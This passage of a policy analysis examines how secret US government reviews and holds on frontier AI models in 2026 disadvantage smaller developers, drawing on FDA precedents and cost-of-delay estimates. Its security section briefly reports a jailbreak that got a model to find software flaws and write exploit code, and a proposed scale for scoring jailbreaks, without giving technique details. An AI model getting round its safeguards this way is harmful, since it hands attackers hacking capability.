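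The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, presented it to invited companies on 4 August, and declined to publish it.

### Is it a licence?

The five questions from the first section give different answers for the order, the directive and the GPT-5.6 preview.

| | Executive order as written | Directive of 12 June | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed without a reply? | Yes | No | Legally yes, but OpenAI waited |
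| Can the authority refuse? | No | Yes | Officially no |
| Criteria | A classified test decides which models are covered | None given in detail | None published |
| Burden of proof | On nobody | In practice on Anthropic | In practice on OpenAI |
| Appeal | None; the order creates no enforceable rights | Anthropic negotiated instead | None, since officially there was no decision |

The directive was a licensing requirement in the ordinary sense. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended it with a letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, telling Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity. A licensing authority might attach the same conditions to an approval.

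The preview is harder to classify. OpenAI described the preview's limits as a short-term step taken at the government's request. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. The official added that any tests or meetings were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

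Lutnick's own words fit this account poorly. He wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to evaluate and approve its models. According to Axios' source, he also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

Critics argue that OpenAI had little choice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, contends that the administration's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one, because the directive against Anthropic implicitly threatened everyone else. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, which is some evidence against this reading. Even so, by 26 June OpenAI knew what had happened to a company that turned down a similar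 request.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that secret testing rules violate the rule of law and could become as prescriptive as a licence. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. Transformer, an AI publication more sympathetic to regulation, accepts that a licence may be necessary but calls this the worst version of one, because officials acted after the launch and without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

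These critics would disagree about what a good law should contain, but they all complain that nobody can check whether officials treat two companies alike. The government had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of its models, and Transformer said it was hard to tell whether the directive came from fear of the model or dislike of the company. Published criteria would have let outsiders compare how officials treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

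### The security reasons

The administration had a serious concern. Anthropic itself writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who could remove Fable 5's safeguards would have much the same tool. Before the directive, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them.

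Anthropic then tested older models on the same tasks. Several found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model tested could write the exploit, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its results are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published no findings. If the results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capabilities.

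One official gave Axios a different reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak and reapply if that was the problem, but no change to the model would help if the government needed time to secure its systems. The directive's letter gave no details of the concern, so the company had to work out in meetings which remedy officials wanted.

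The directive led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The danger it guards against is probably small, and the filter also interrupts harmless coding requests more often.

The company also proposed a way to score jailbreaks, on the ground that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Officials or developers would consider four things:

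- how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials might still have acted because of the others, but with a published scale they would have had to explain which.

For GPT-5.6, the reason Axios' source gave was its "Mythos-like" capability and the need to check that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version of the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, which is a fair argument for a cautious launch.

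### How long customers waited

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 12 June to 1 July | 12 to 26 June for some US organisations, longer for others | 26 June to 9 July |
| Days | 19 | At least 14 | 13 |
| Who had access | No customers | No customers, then approved US organisations | About 20 approved companies at first |
| What the company could still sell | Its older models | Its older models | Its older models |

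The 13-day delay for GPT-5.6 runs from the date OpenAI had planned for an open launch, so it excludes the earlier testing. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month by then. The restriction covered all three versions, including Luna, the fast and cheap one. If only the strongest version had worried officials, OpenAI could have sold the other two in the meantime.

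These documented delays affected incumbents. For almost three weeks, Anthropic competed without its best product against its rivals, including any challengers. But both incumbents could still offer older models, which Dunmore doesn't have.

Unlike a delay, a recall also forces existing customers to switch models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn, and customers had already begun to build on it. A large company can move its customers to an older model, as Anthropic could. Customers of a company with only one model would have to go to a competitor, and some wouldn't come back.

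### Preparing for a secret threshold

The harm to challengers is mostly a prediction so far, but the procedure gives good reasons to expect it.

Dunmore can tell whether a duty applies under California's law by counting its training operations, but it can't check itself against a classified threshold. It would have to ask the government, and the order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so they decide how much to explain. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to test their own models for hacking ability and to consider whether their staff need security clearances. Dunmore may have no cleared staff, in which case it would learn less about its own result than a company that already does classified work.

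The little that outsiders know about the August framework comes from leaks. It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but neither term is clearly defined, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, rather than a single office. Companies should submit models that are as close to release as possible. During the 30 days, the models are kept in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access.

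The last two terms would be expensive for Dunmore. Officials would begin only when the model was nearly finished, so the review would delay the release by up to a month. If the engineers couldn't use the model freely during that month, they would also struggle to fix faults or prepare the launch. An incumbent's engineers could work on another model in the meantime.

Suppose 30 of Dunmore's 80 employees are foreign nationals. An order on the same terms as the directive against Anthropic would bar them from the company's only model, including for safety work.

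Newcomers also have less chance to learn from other companies' reviews. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on the models it reviews.

### Choosing the first customers

The government took part in choosing who could use GPT-5.6 first. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. Choosing the first users this way can be sensible for a security product. If a model finds flaws in the software that runs power stations, it is better for the power companies to have the model before criminals do.

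The choice of trusted partners also affects competition among customers. Suppose two start-ups sell tools for finding software flaws and only one is a trusted partner. The partner can start building on GPT-5.6 13 days before its competitor. One short delay may not matter much, but if the same thing happens with every new model, the excluded company will always start later. Protect Democracy points out that independent and open-source developers have no apparent way to become trusted partners, and that the government hasn't published the partners' names or how it chose them.

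A challenger selling its own model, such as Dunmore, would face a different problem, because its first customers might be small or foreign firms that officials have never heard of. If officials preferred firms they knew, Dunmore would have to spend its preview period finding new customers instead of serving the ones it had. So far this is only a possibility, since nobody has published a case in which officials rejected a challenger's customers.

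Secret selection is also open to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving only one political party early access before an election, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The think tank, which generally opposes this president, concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in a similar way. But nobody outside the government could detect such favouritism without a list of partners and the reasons for choosing them.

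### Contacts in Washington

Both companies needed extensive contact with the government to get their models released. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June and spoke to Lutnick the day before the restrictions became public. OpenAI also kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions during the tests. Anthropic dealt with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies over ten weeks. It promised the government dedicated research teams and significant computing power.

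Dunmore couldn't match this. If it sent five engineers to Washington for six weeks, it would be without 6% of its staff just before its launch. It could promise officials very little computing power, and its chief executive may not be able to reach the Commerce Secretary by phone. The order doesn't make such offers a condition of release, but without written conditions a newcomer can't tell which parts of Anthropic's bargain were necessary.

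The largest companies also helped shape the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), though an official said the government was talking to "many more" companies. Attendees at the August briefing couldn't photograph or scan the document and have had to rely on memory since, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

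Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists a variety of smaller companies among those at the August briefing.

Smaller labs have told reporters they worry that the market could split between "government-approved" models and the rest (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Nolan doesn't name the labs, so it is hard to judge how many share the worry. Others in the industry told Semafor that companies without a briefing may not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it. That would be bad for safety as well as competition, since officials would see fewer models.

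Levi and colleagues expect that companies that don't take part could also be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves. This is a lawyer's forecast from June, before the framework existed, but it matches the smaller labs' fear.

### Open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, and nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This could help a challenger like Dunmore, which could launch on 1 June without a review if it published its weights. Export controls, which stopped Anthropic's models, would also do little to restrict published weights.

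But Nolan reports that some open-weight developers fear the exemption will hurt them, because cautious customers may prefer a closed model that the government has tested. These developers aren't sure whether they could voluntarily submit a model for testing to reassure customers in the same way. The framework could let them do so at little cost, and CAISI could issue the same short statement for every model it tests.

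The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering extending the reviews to these models. A challenger that chose to publish its weights partly to avoid review could lose the exemption before it finished training.

The exemption works against safety because it gives developers that want to avoid a 30-day review a reason to choose a type of release that officials can't reverse.

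The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, argues that voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for those models. He is probably right, since a Chinese developer has little reason to give American officials early access. Others expect the framework to help Chinese developers by slowing their closed American competitors, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) made a similar forecast in June. There are no figures yet on customers who switched to a Chinese model because of a review.

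### What the government could publish

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the hacking test, since leaked questions would make it easier to game and might show attackers which weaknesses the government considers most serious. But the framework isn't classified, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The argument that the framework is still changing is weaker, because agencies routinely publish changing rules and date each version.

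More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to release the framework. By 15 September, Protect Democracy's lawsuit had produced only 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that a White House office had declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

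The administration could keep the test secret and still publish most of what a challenger needs: which office to contact, what to send, how long each stage can last, who may become a trusted partner, and who already is one. It could also offer a public test for the easy cases. For example, a model that scored no higher on a public hacking test than one already on general sale would be exempt from review. Dunmore could run that test itself in April and know whether its June launch would face review. Officials would have to keep the test up to date and check a sample of the results.

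Stopping a model already on sale requires more than a published procedure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair and clear. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, with their written findings and fast hearings, would come much closer to that standard than the directive, which arrived by letter on a Friday evening.

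## Estimating what approval delay costs a challenger

The US government's holds in the summer of 2026 affected two companies that could keep selling older models. Nobody has measured how a similar wait affects a company with no other product, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

A developer waiting for approval spends cash and misses sales. By the time it launches, its competitors' models may be better or cheaper.

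### Cash, sales and ageing

Harrow, a hypothetical challenger larger than Dunmore, has $600 million, spends $60 million a month and has just finished training its first model. Without sales, its cash will last ten months. A 30-day hold uses 10% of the cash, and a 90-day hold uses $180 million, or 30%.

Harrow's real margin is thinner, because it has to raise money before its cash runs out. Suppose investors want to see two months of sales and then take four months to complete a deal. If we ignore revenue from those sales, Harrow must launch within four months of finishing the model, and a 90-day hold would use up three of them.

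To estimate the cost of ageing, suppose a model's earning power halves every six months from the day the developer completes it, whether or not anyone is using it. After a hold of T months, the model earns 2^(−T/6) times what it would have earned with an immediate launch:

> share of lifetime value lost = 1 − 2^(−T/6)

This comes to about 11% for a 30-day hold and 29% for a 90-day hold. The percentage doesn't depend on how slowly customers sign up, provided the hold delays every sign-up by T months.

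The six-month figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Earning power halves every | Lost in 30 days | Lost in 60 days | Lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 6 months | 11% | 21% | 29% |
| 12 months | 6% | 11% | 16% |

Some prices have fallen much faster than this. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi cut the price of access to its MiMo models by up to 99% in May. It also reports that companies save 60% to 90% on most of their AI work by sending routine tasks to efficient open models. A challenger competing for those tasks might have a half-life closer to three months, while one with a specialised product might have a longer one.

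The $180 million in cash and the 29% loss in value shouldn't be added together. Harrow would pay its staff and rent computers with or without the hold, so the $180 million measures how close the hold brings it to running out of money. The 29% measures how much income it loses, including the sales it misses during the 90 days. If the model didn't age, Harrow would make the same sales three months later and lose only the interest. The 29% doesn't include the loss from customers who sign with a competitor and never come back. If one in ten did so, Harrow would keep about 64% of the model's original value instead of 71%.

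If the model could earn $40 million a month when new, its lifetime sales would be about $346 million, and a 90-day hold would cost Harrow about $101 million of that.

The same hold would cost an incumbent more, about $1 billion if its new model would add $400 million a month to its revenue at first. But if its older models earn $2 billion a month, it would take in about $6 billion while it waits, so the hold wouldn't threaten its survival.

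### Uncertain waits

*The Effect of Uncertainty in Regulatory Delay on the Rate of Innovation*, a 1979 theoretical paper by the economist Ronald Braeutigam, showed that a company that cares only about its average profit can prefer an uncertain delay to a certain one of the same average length. In Braeutigam's example, an innovation earns $1 million a year once the regulator allows it, and the company discounts future income at 10% a year. If the delay is certain to last two years, the innovation is worth $8.18 million. If the delay is equally likely to last one, two or three years, the innovation is worth $8.22 million on average, because the company gains slightly more from launching a year early than it loses from launching a year late.

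The same arithmetic applies to an ageing model if the company can survive the longest wait. Now suppose Harrow has only four months of cash left when it applies. One authority always takes three months, while another usually takes one month but takes five in a quarter of cases.

| | Always three months | One month (75%) or five months (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 3 months | 2 months |
| Average value kept by a company with ample cash | 71% | 81% |
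| Average value kept by Harrow | 71% | 67% |
| Harrow's chance of running out of cash | None | 25% |

Harrow is better off with the slower authority, even though approval there takes a month longer on average. The table assigns the model no value if Harrow fails, which slightly overstates the loss, since a competitor might buy it cheaply. An investor might also lend Harrow enough to survive a fifth month, but would have to lend without knowing when the wait will end.

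Braeutigam notes that a company may prefer certainty if it strongly dislikes risk, or if coordinating its plans around a changing date is expensive. An AI developer that rents computers by the month and promises customers a launch date has these coordination costs.

Incumbents and challengers may therefore ask for different rules. A rich company has reason to favour whichever procedure is fastest on average, while Harrow needs a date it can rely on.

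Competitors can also lengthen the wait. Braeutigam recounts how the Southern Railway designed a large aluminium grain car and proposed rates averaging 60% below existing ones. Barge operators objected, and the Interstate Commerce Commission approved the rates only in August 1965, four years after they were due to start. A licensing law that let incumbents intervene in a challenger's application would invite the same tactic.

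### Evidence from medical devices and drugs

The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can compare hundreds of applications. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first company to seek FDA approval for a new type of high-risk medical device with later applicants. The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer, which implies about 28 months rather than 21. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. A Smith School of Business summary of the research equates the delay to 16–21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself.

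Small companies were less willing to go first. An earlier version of the study, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014), found that the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Small companies may have other reasons not to go first, such as the cost of clinical trials, so the delay probably explains only part of the gap.

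This finding does not apply neatly to AI, because most challengers are followers, and followers had the shorter wait. A company selling a model similar to its competitors' might benefit from what officials had learned from reviewing incumbents' models. A company with an unusual design could face the pioneer's delay, which would hurt it more than a device maker. If a model's value halves every six months, a 7.2-month delay would destroy 56% of it.

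Drug reviews are closer to a challenger's situation. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40% of the applications from the largest companies but 15% of those from small ones. About a quarter of the small companies' drugs never won approval. Earlier studies generally left out unapproved drugs, and including them roughly doubled the estimated effect of company size.

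Carpenter and colleagues attribute 30% to 55% of the large companies' advantage to officials' familiarity with them. Officials can't directly observe how careful a company is, but they learn from its earlier applications. A company with about six more past applications than another could expect a review about three months shorter. The researchers found no consistent sign that lobbying or political influence explained the difference. Their data cover only drugs that companies submitted, so the advantage may be larger if small companies gave up before applying.

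*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker 2010) tests whether a drug's order of entry affected how long the FDA took to review it, using 1,080 drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA eventually approved. Later entrants to the market for a disease waited longer. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of a drug's entry order was associated with 3.6 more months of review. Differences between diseases explained much of this pattern, but differences between companies did not. Later entrants probably waited longer because patients press harder for the first treatment for a disease than for subsequent ones.

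Regulators would know an AI challenger's kind of product but not the company. Stern's results suggest a shorter wait for it, and the drug studies suggest a longer one. The effect of regulators' familiarity with a company probably transfers best, because an AI office would deal with the same few incumbents several times a year. Reputation should matter less than it does for drugs because officials can test a model's abilities themselves, but they would still have to judge whether a company's account of its security is reliable. The parallel is looser for public pressure, but once people have several good models to choose from, few will write to a legislator to demand another.

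Companies in slower industries can still be profitable after much longer waits. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research by Brookes and Downes on new food ingredients, which typically take 12 to 18 months to authorise. Companies could still expect a return of about 16% to 26%, close to their target. If an AI model's value halves every six months, it would lose 75% of its value in 12 months and 87.5% in 18.

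When a patent sets the length of a product's commercial life, lawmakers can also compensate for delay by extending protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort by about 13%. A similar extension wouldn't help Harrow, whose AI model loses value because competitors improve theirs.

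### Is the cost of delay exaggerated?

Review costs little compared with building frontier AI. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. A company that can raise $10 billion to compete with them can probably raise another $180 million to survive a hold.

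But the review comes after Harrow has spent its training budget, when it has the least cash and no sales to show investors. The argument would also weaken if training became cheaper, because the wait would then make up a larger share of the cost of entry. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible AI markets, including one in which the cost of training and running capable models falls sharply and more companies catch up.

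Approval might also raise Harrow's sales enough to offset the delay. A hospital that has never heard of Harrow may buy its model once a government office has tested it, and investors may be reassured too. Incumbents already have a reputation, so they have less to gain. With a six-month half-life, approval would have to raise Harrow's sales by 12% to make up for a 30-day hold and by 41% for a 90-day hold. An increase of 12% seems plausible for a company selling to hospitals and banks, but 41% is a lot to expect from a certificate that every competitor also has. A voluntary test could provide much of the same benefit, and Harrow could sell to less cautious customers in the meantime.

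### Holding back the leaders

A hold on the leading companies could help challengers by giving them time to catch up. In the summer and autumn of 2026, people debated whether it would, as part of a wider argument about slowing AI development.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted a collective arrangement because a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September the labs were urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field.

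Critics of the employees' letter suspected a different motive. In reactions collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, many people complained that the signatories could stop work themselves. Others accused incumbents of using the government to block anyone not already at the frontier. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the fear that a slowdown could consolidate the leading labs' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

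The accusation of bad faith looks weak for at least some of the people involved. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September rather than contribute to what Coxon saw as a reckless race. But even a sincere request can protect incumbents, depending on what the government restricts and for whom.

Suppose a leader would launch a new model on 1 January and Harrow would match it on 1 July. If officials delay the leader's launch by 90 days but don't delay Harrow's, the gap shrinks from six months to three, and Harrow gains customers it would otherwise have missed. But the leader's engineers can keep working during the delay and may use the unreleased model to help build the next one, so the leader's technical lead may not shrink.

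If a licence applies equally to all frontier developers and officials hold every frontier model for 90 days, the leader launches in April and Harrow around the end of September. The gap is six months again, but Harrow has spent an extra $180 million before its first sale.

Under a pause on training above a certain size, Harrow could catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. Its model would also keep its value longer, because better models would appear less often. If the half-life rose from six months to twelve, a 90-day review would reduce the model's value by 16% instead of 29%. But Harrow would run out of cash just as fast, and the leaders could use the pause to sign customers and build data centres. At the rate West reports, the four largest spenders would invest about $175 billion in three months.

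Gahntz's scenarios suggest that catching up would be worth most if customers treat models as interchangeable. Harrow could then draw level and compete on price. But if each new generation needs far more capital than the last, a few months' pause wouldn't close the gap.

Some evidence suggests that customers moved to followers while Washington restricted the leaders. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported in July that use of Chinese models was rising fast, and that the American start-up Cursor had built its latest model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But these customers were mainly trying to cut their AI bills, so the holds probably explain little of the shift.

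Delaying approval only for the leading developers would probably shrink their commercial lead, at least briefly, but delaying it equally for everyone is more likely to entrench that lead, because a challenger may run out of money before the leaders do.

### Making the wait cheaper

A fixed deadline protects a company short of cash. If officials had 30 days and could take one 15-day extension, Harrow could budget for a worst-case delay of 45 days, which would cost it $90 million in cash and 16% of the model's value.

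But officials may rush to meet a deadline. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains that American law set the FDA targets of ten months for a standard drug application and six for a priority one. It describes research by Carpenter and two co-authors, who found that approvals bunched just before the deadline and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. An AI office could reduce the rush by setting earlier dates for parts of the work, such as finishing its own tests by day 20.

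Early advice can shorten the review itself. The 2014 version of Stern's study found that published guidance cut later applicants' approval times by about 40%. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports savings of 2.8 to 6.6 months for four types of device. The same percentage reduction at an AI office would shorten a 90-day review to 54 days. Harrow would use $108 million in cash instead of $180 million, and lose 19% of the model's value instead of 29%. The percentage may not carry over to AI, but trying written guidance would cost little.

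Officials can also do part of the review while the model is still in training. They can examine the company's security and its plan for monitoring customers, and begin testing unfinished versions. They would still need time with the final version, but if they completed 60 days of a 90-day review during training, Harrow would wait only 30 days after finishing the model. That would save it $120 million in cash and avoid about $64 million in lost sales.

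Harrow spends $2 million a day, so waiving a $2 million fee would save it only as much as finishing the review one day sooner. Dunmore spends $5 million a month, so the same fee equals 12 days of its spending. Scaling fees to company size is therefore worth doing for the smallest developers, but Harrow would gain more if incumbents' fees paid for extra examiners.

Fees could also make the regulator too dependent on the industry's money, as critics warned when Congress made drug companies help pay for FDA reviews. An AI office with five or ten fee-payers could be even more dependent, because losing one might cut its budget sharply. Congress could set the office's budget in advance and cover any shortfall from general taxation.

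## Sorting models into risk classes: medical devices as a template

A government can apply different tiers to different frontier models. In the United States, a company that makes bedpans must register with the FDA. A company that makes powered wheelchairs must show that its chair is much like one already on sale, and a pacemaker company must present clinical evidence. A law that sorted AI models in the same way could reserve long reviews for the few that need them.

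### How the FDA sorts devices

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 types of device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. Makers of low-risk class I devices register, list their products and follow general controls, such as rules on labelling and fault reports. They can usually start selling without a review.

For a moderate-risk *class II* device, the company usually files a *510(k)*, which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company may also have to meet special controls, such as a performance standard. High-risk *class III* devices generally need *premarket approval*, for which the company must show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that many controls apply to every device, so the duties for higher classes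 come on top of the basic ones.

A new type of device has no existing device to be equivalent to, so it starts in class III even if it is harmless. Since 1997, its maker has been able to ask the FDA to put it in class I or II through the *De Novo* route. If the FDA agrees, later companies can file a 510(k) that compares their products with the first one.

The 510(k) is officially called "premarket notification", but a company can't sell its device until the FDA finds it equivalent. It therefore counts as a licence with a narrow test under the five questions in the first section.

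An older estimate, still widely quoted, puts about 47% of devices in class I, 43% in class II and 10% in class III. Full reviews are rarer than the class III share suggests. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* counts 4,151 510(k)s and 69 De Novo requests in fiscal 2025. In the same year, companies submitted 88 applications for premarket approval or for a major change to an approved device.

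| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Average days to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration only | $13,785 a year | Same, but the FDA can waive renewals for hardship | No review |
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 144 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 248 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 320 |

The fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027. The review times come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) and cover applications from fiscal 2024, the latest year for which the FDA has decided nearly all applications.

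The FDA met its 90-day target for about 99% of those 510(k)s, but the average company waited 144 days because the target counts only the days when the FDA is working on the file. The agency had the average file for 75 days, and the company spent the other 69 answering questions. An AI law should set deadlines in calendar days. Otherwise, a regulator could meet every deadline while a new entrant ran out of money.

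Officials also tend to use all the time they have. At least 60% of the decisions on premarket approval came between day 175 and day 180 of a 180-day target.

Premarket approvals that the FDA granted in the first half of 2026 took an average of 599 days, up from 402 a year earlier (MedTech Dive, 2026). The FDA granted only 23, and a few very slow cases raised the average. The analyst who compiled the figures noted that timing matters most to smaller companies, because it determines how long their cash must last.

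An AI model would lose much of its value during any of these waits. If its earning power halved every six months, as in the earlier example, the loss would be about 43% during an average 510(k) review and 71% during an average premarket approval review.

Most companies that use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device, are small, and this route has a lower success rate than the 510(k) route. In fiscal 2025, 81% of companies making De Novo requests qualified as small businesses, compared with 51% of those filing 510(k)s. The FDA granted 40% of the De Novo requests it accepted for review in fiscal 2024 and cleared 83% of the 510(k)s it accepted that year.

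Reduced fees don't help much with this. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young device companies, whose estimates of the cost of FDA requirements averaged $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for premarket approval. Even the full fee is about 0.1% of the cost of a 510(k) and under 1% of the cost of premarket approval. The small-business fee for premarket approval is less than Dunmore spends in a day, but Dunmore has about $55 million in the bank and couldn't afford a $75 million process.

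### What happened when devices moved down a class

Rogers measured the burden of strict review by studying medical devices that the FDA moved to a lower risk class. The study covers 12 device types that the FDA moved from class III to class II on its own initiative, and a larger group that it moved from class II to class I. Rogers compared each type with similar types that stayed in their class at the time, including some that the FDA moved years later. If patents rose by nine a year for the devices that moved and by two for the others, the estimated effect would be seven more patents a year.

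This method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the change. They had done so in the years before each change, and companies found the timing hard to predict, so few are likely to have adjusted early.

| | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up about 62%, but uncertain |
| New companies | Up 600%, counted by FDA filings | Up 72%, counted by patents |
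| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm | No consistent change | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The 600% increase starts from a very low base. A typical class III device type had attracted one new company every ten years, and after the change it attracted about seven per decade. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a discussion of an earlier draft, Fiedler reports that each device type gained about 2.3 new products a year, roughly 30% of them made by new entrants.

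Companies with the least experience of FDA reviews still had the largest proportional increase in filings, about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Rogers also checked whether the new companies were subsidiaries of large ones. Of 20 new makers of spinal implants, only one was.

The price result is less certain. It covers only 15 device types, which an AI model matched to medical procedures. When Rogers used matches made by human medical coders instead, the estimated price drop was about 13%.

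Rogers attributes the improvement in safety largely to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company that complied with class II rules often had a defence in court if its device hurt someone. It lost that defence when the device moved to class I, so it had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large companies. The threat of a lawsuit affects a small company less because it can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. When the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such defence to lose, and safety didn't change.

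An AI law should therefore specify that clearance doesn't protect a developer from being sued. The threat of lawsuits would still do little to restrain Dunmore, whose $55 million wouldn't cover a disaster costing $1 billion. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to buy liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their safety. A premium of $1 million a year would add less than 2% to Dunmore's spending. But insurers have little experience of AI disasters, and if they refused to cover Dunmore, they would in effect be denying it a licence.

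These results don't support relaxing the rules for new AI models. The FDA lowered the risk class only of established devices that it considered relatively safe. Rogers also found that the effect on safety depended on a device's age. In the fitted results, moves from class III to class II improved safety only for device types more than about 30 years old, and moves from class II to class I only for types more than 63 years old. Age is a proxy for how well people understand the ways a device can fail. Millions of users might reveal an AI model's faults much faster, but a model will usually be obsolete within a few years.

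### Recalls of devices cleared by equivalence

Critics of the 510(k) point to recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that Zuckerman and colleagues counted 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a reasonable chance of death or serious harm. In 80 of them (71%), the device had reached the market through a 510(k).

But most devices the FDA reviews take that route, so they would account for most recalls even if they were no riskier than others. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* compares the risk per device for 2008 to 2017. The chance of a recall within nine years was 12.6% for a device with a 510(k) and 32.0% for one with premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through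 the FDA 510(k)*, found that companies recalled 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices with 510(k)s, and 0.3% for the most serious reasons.

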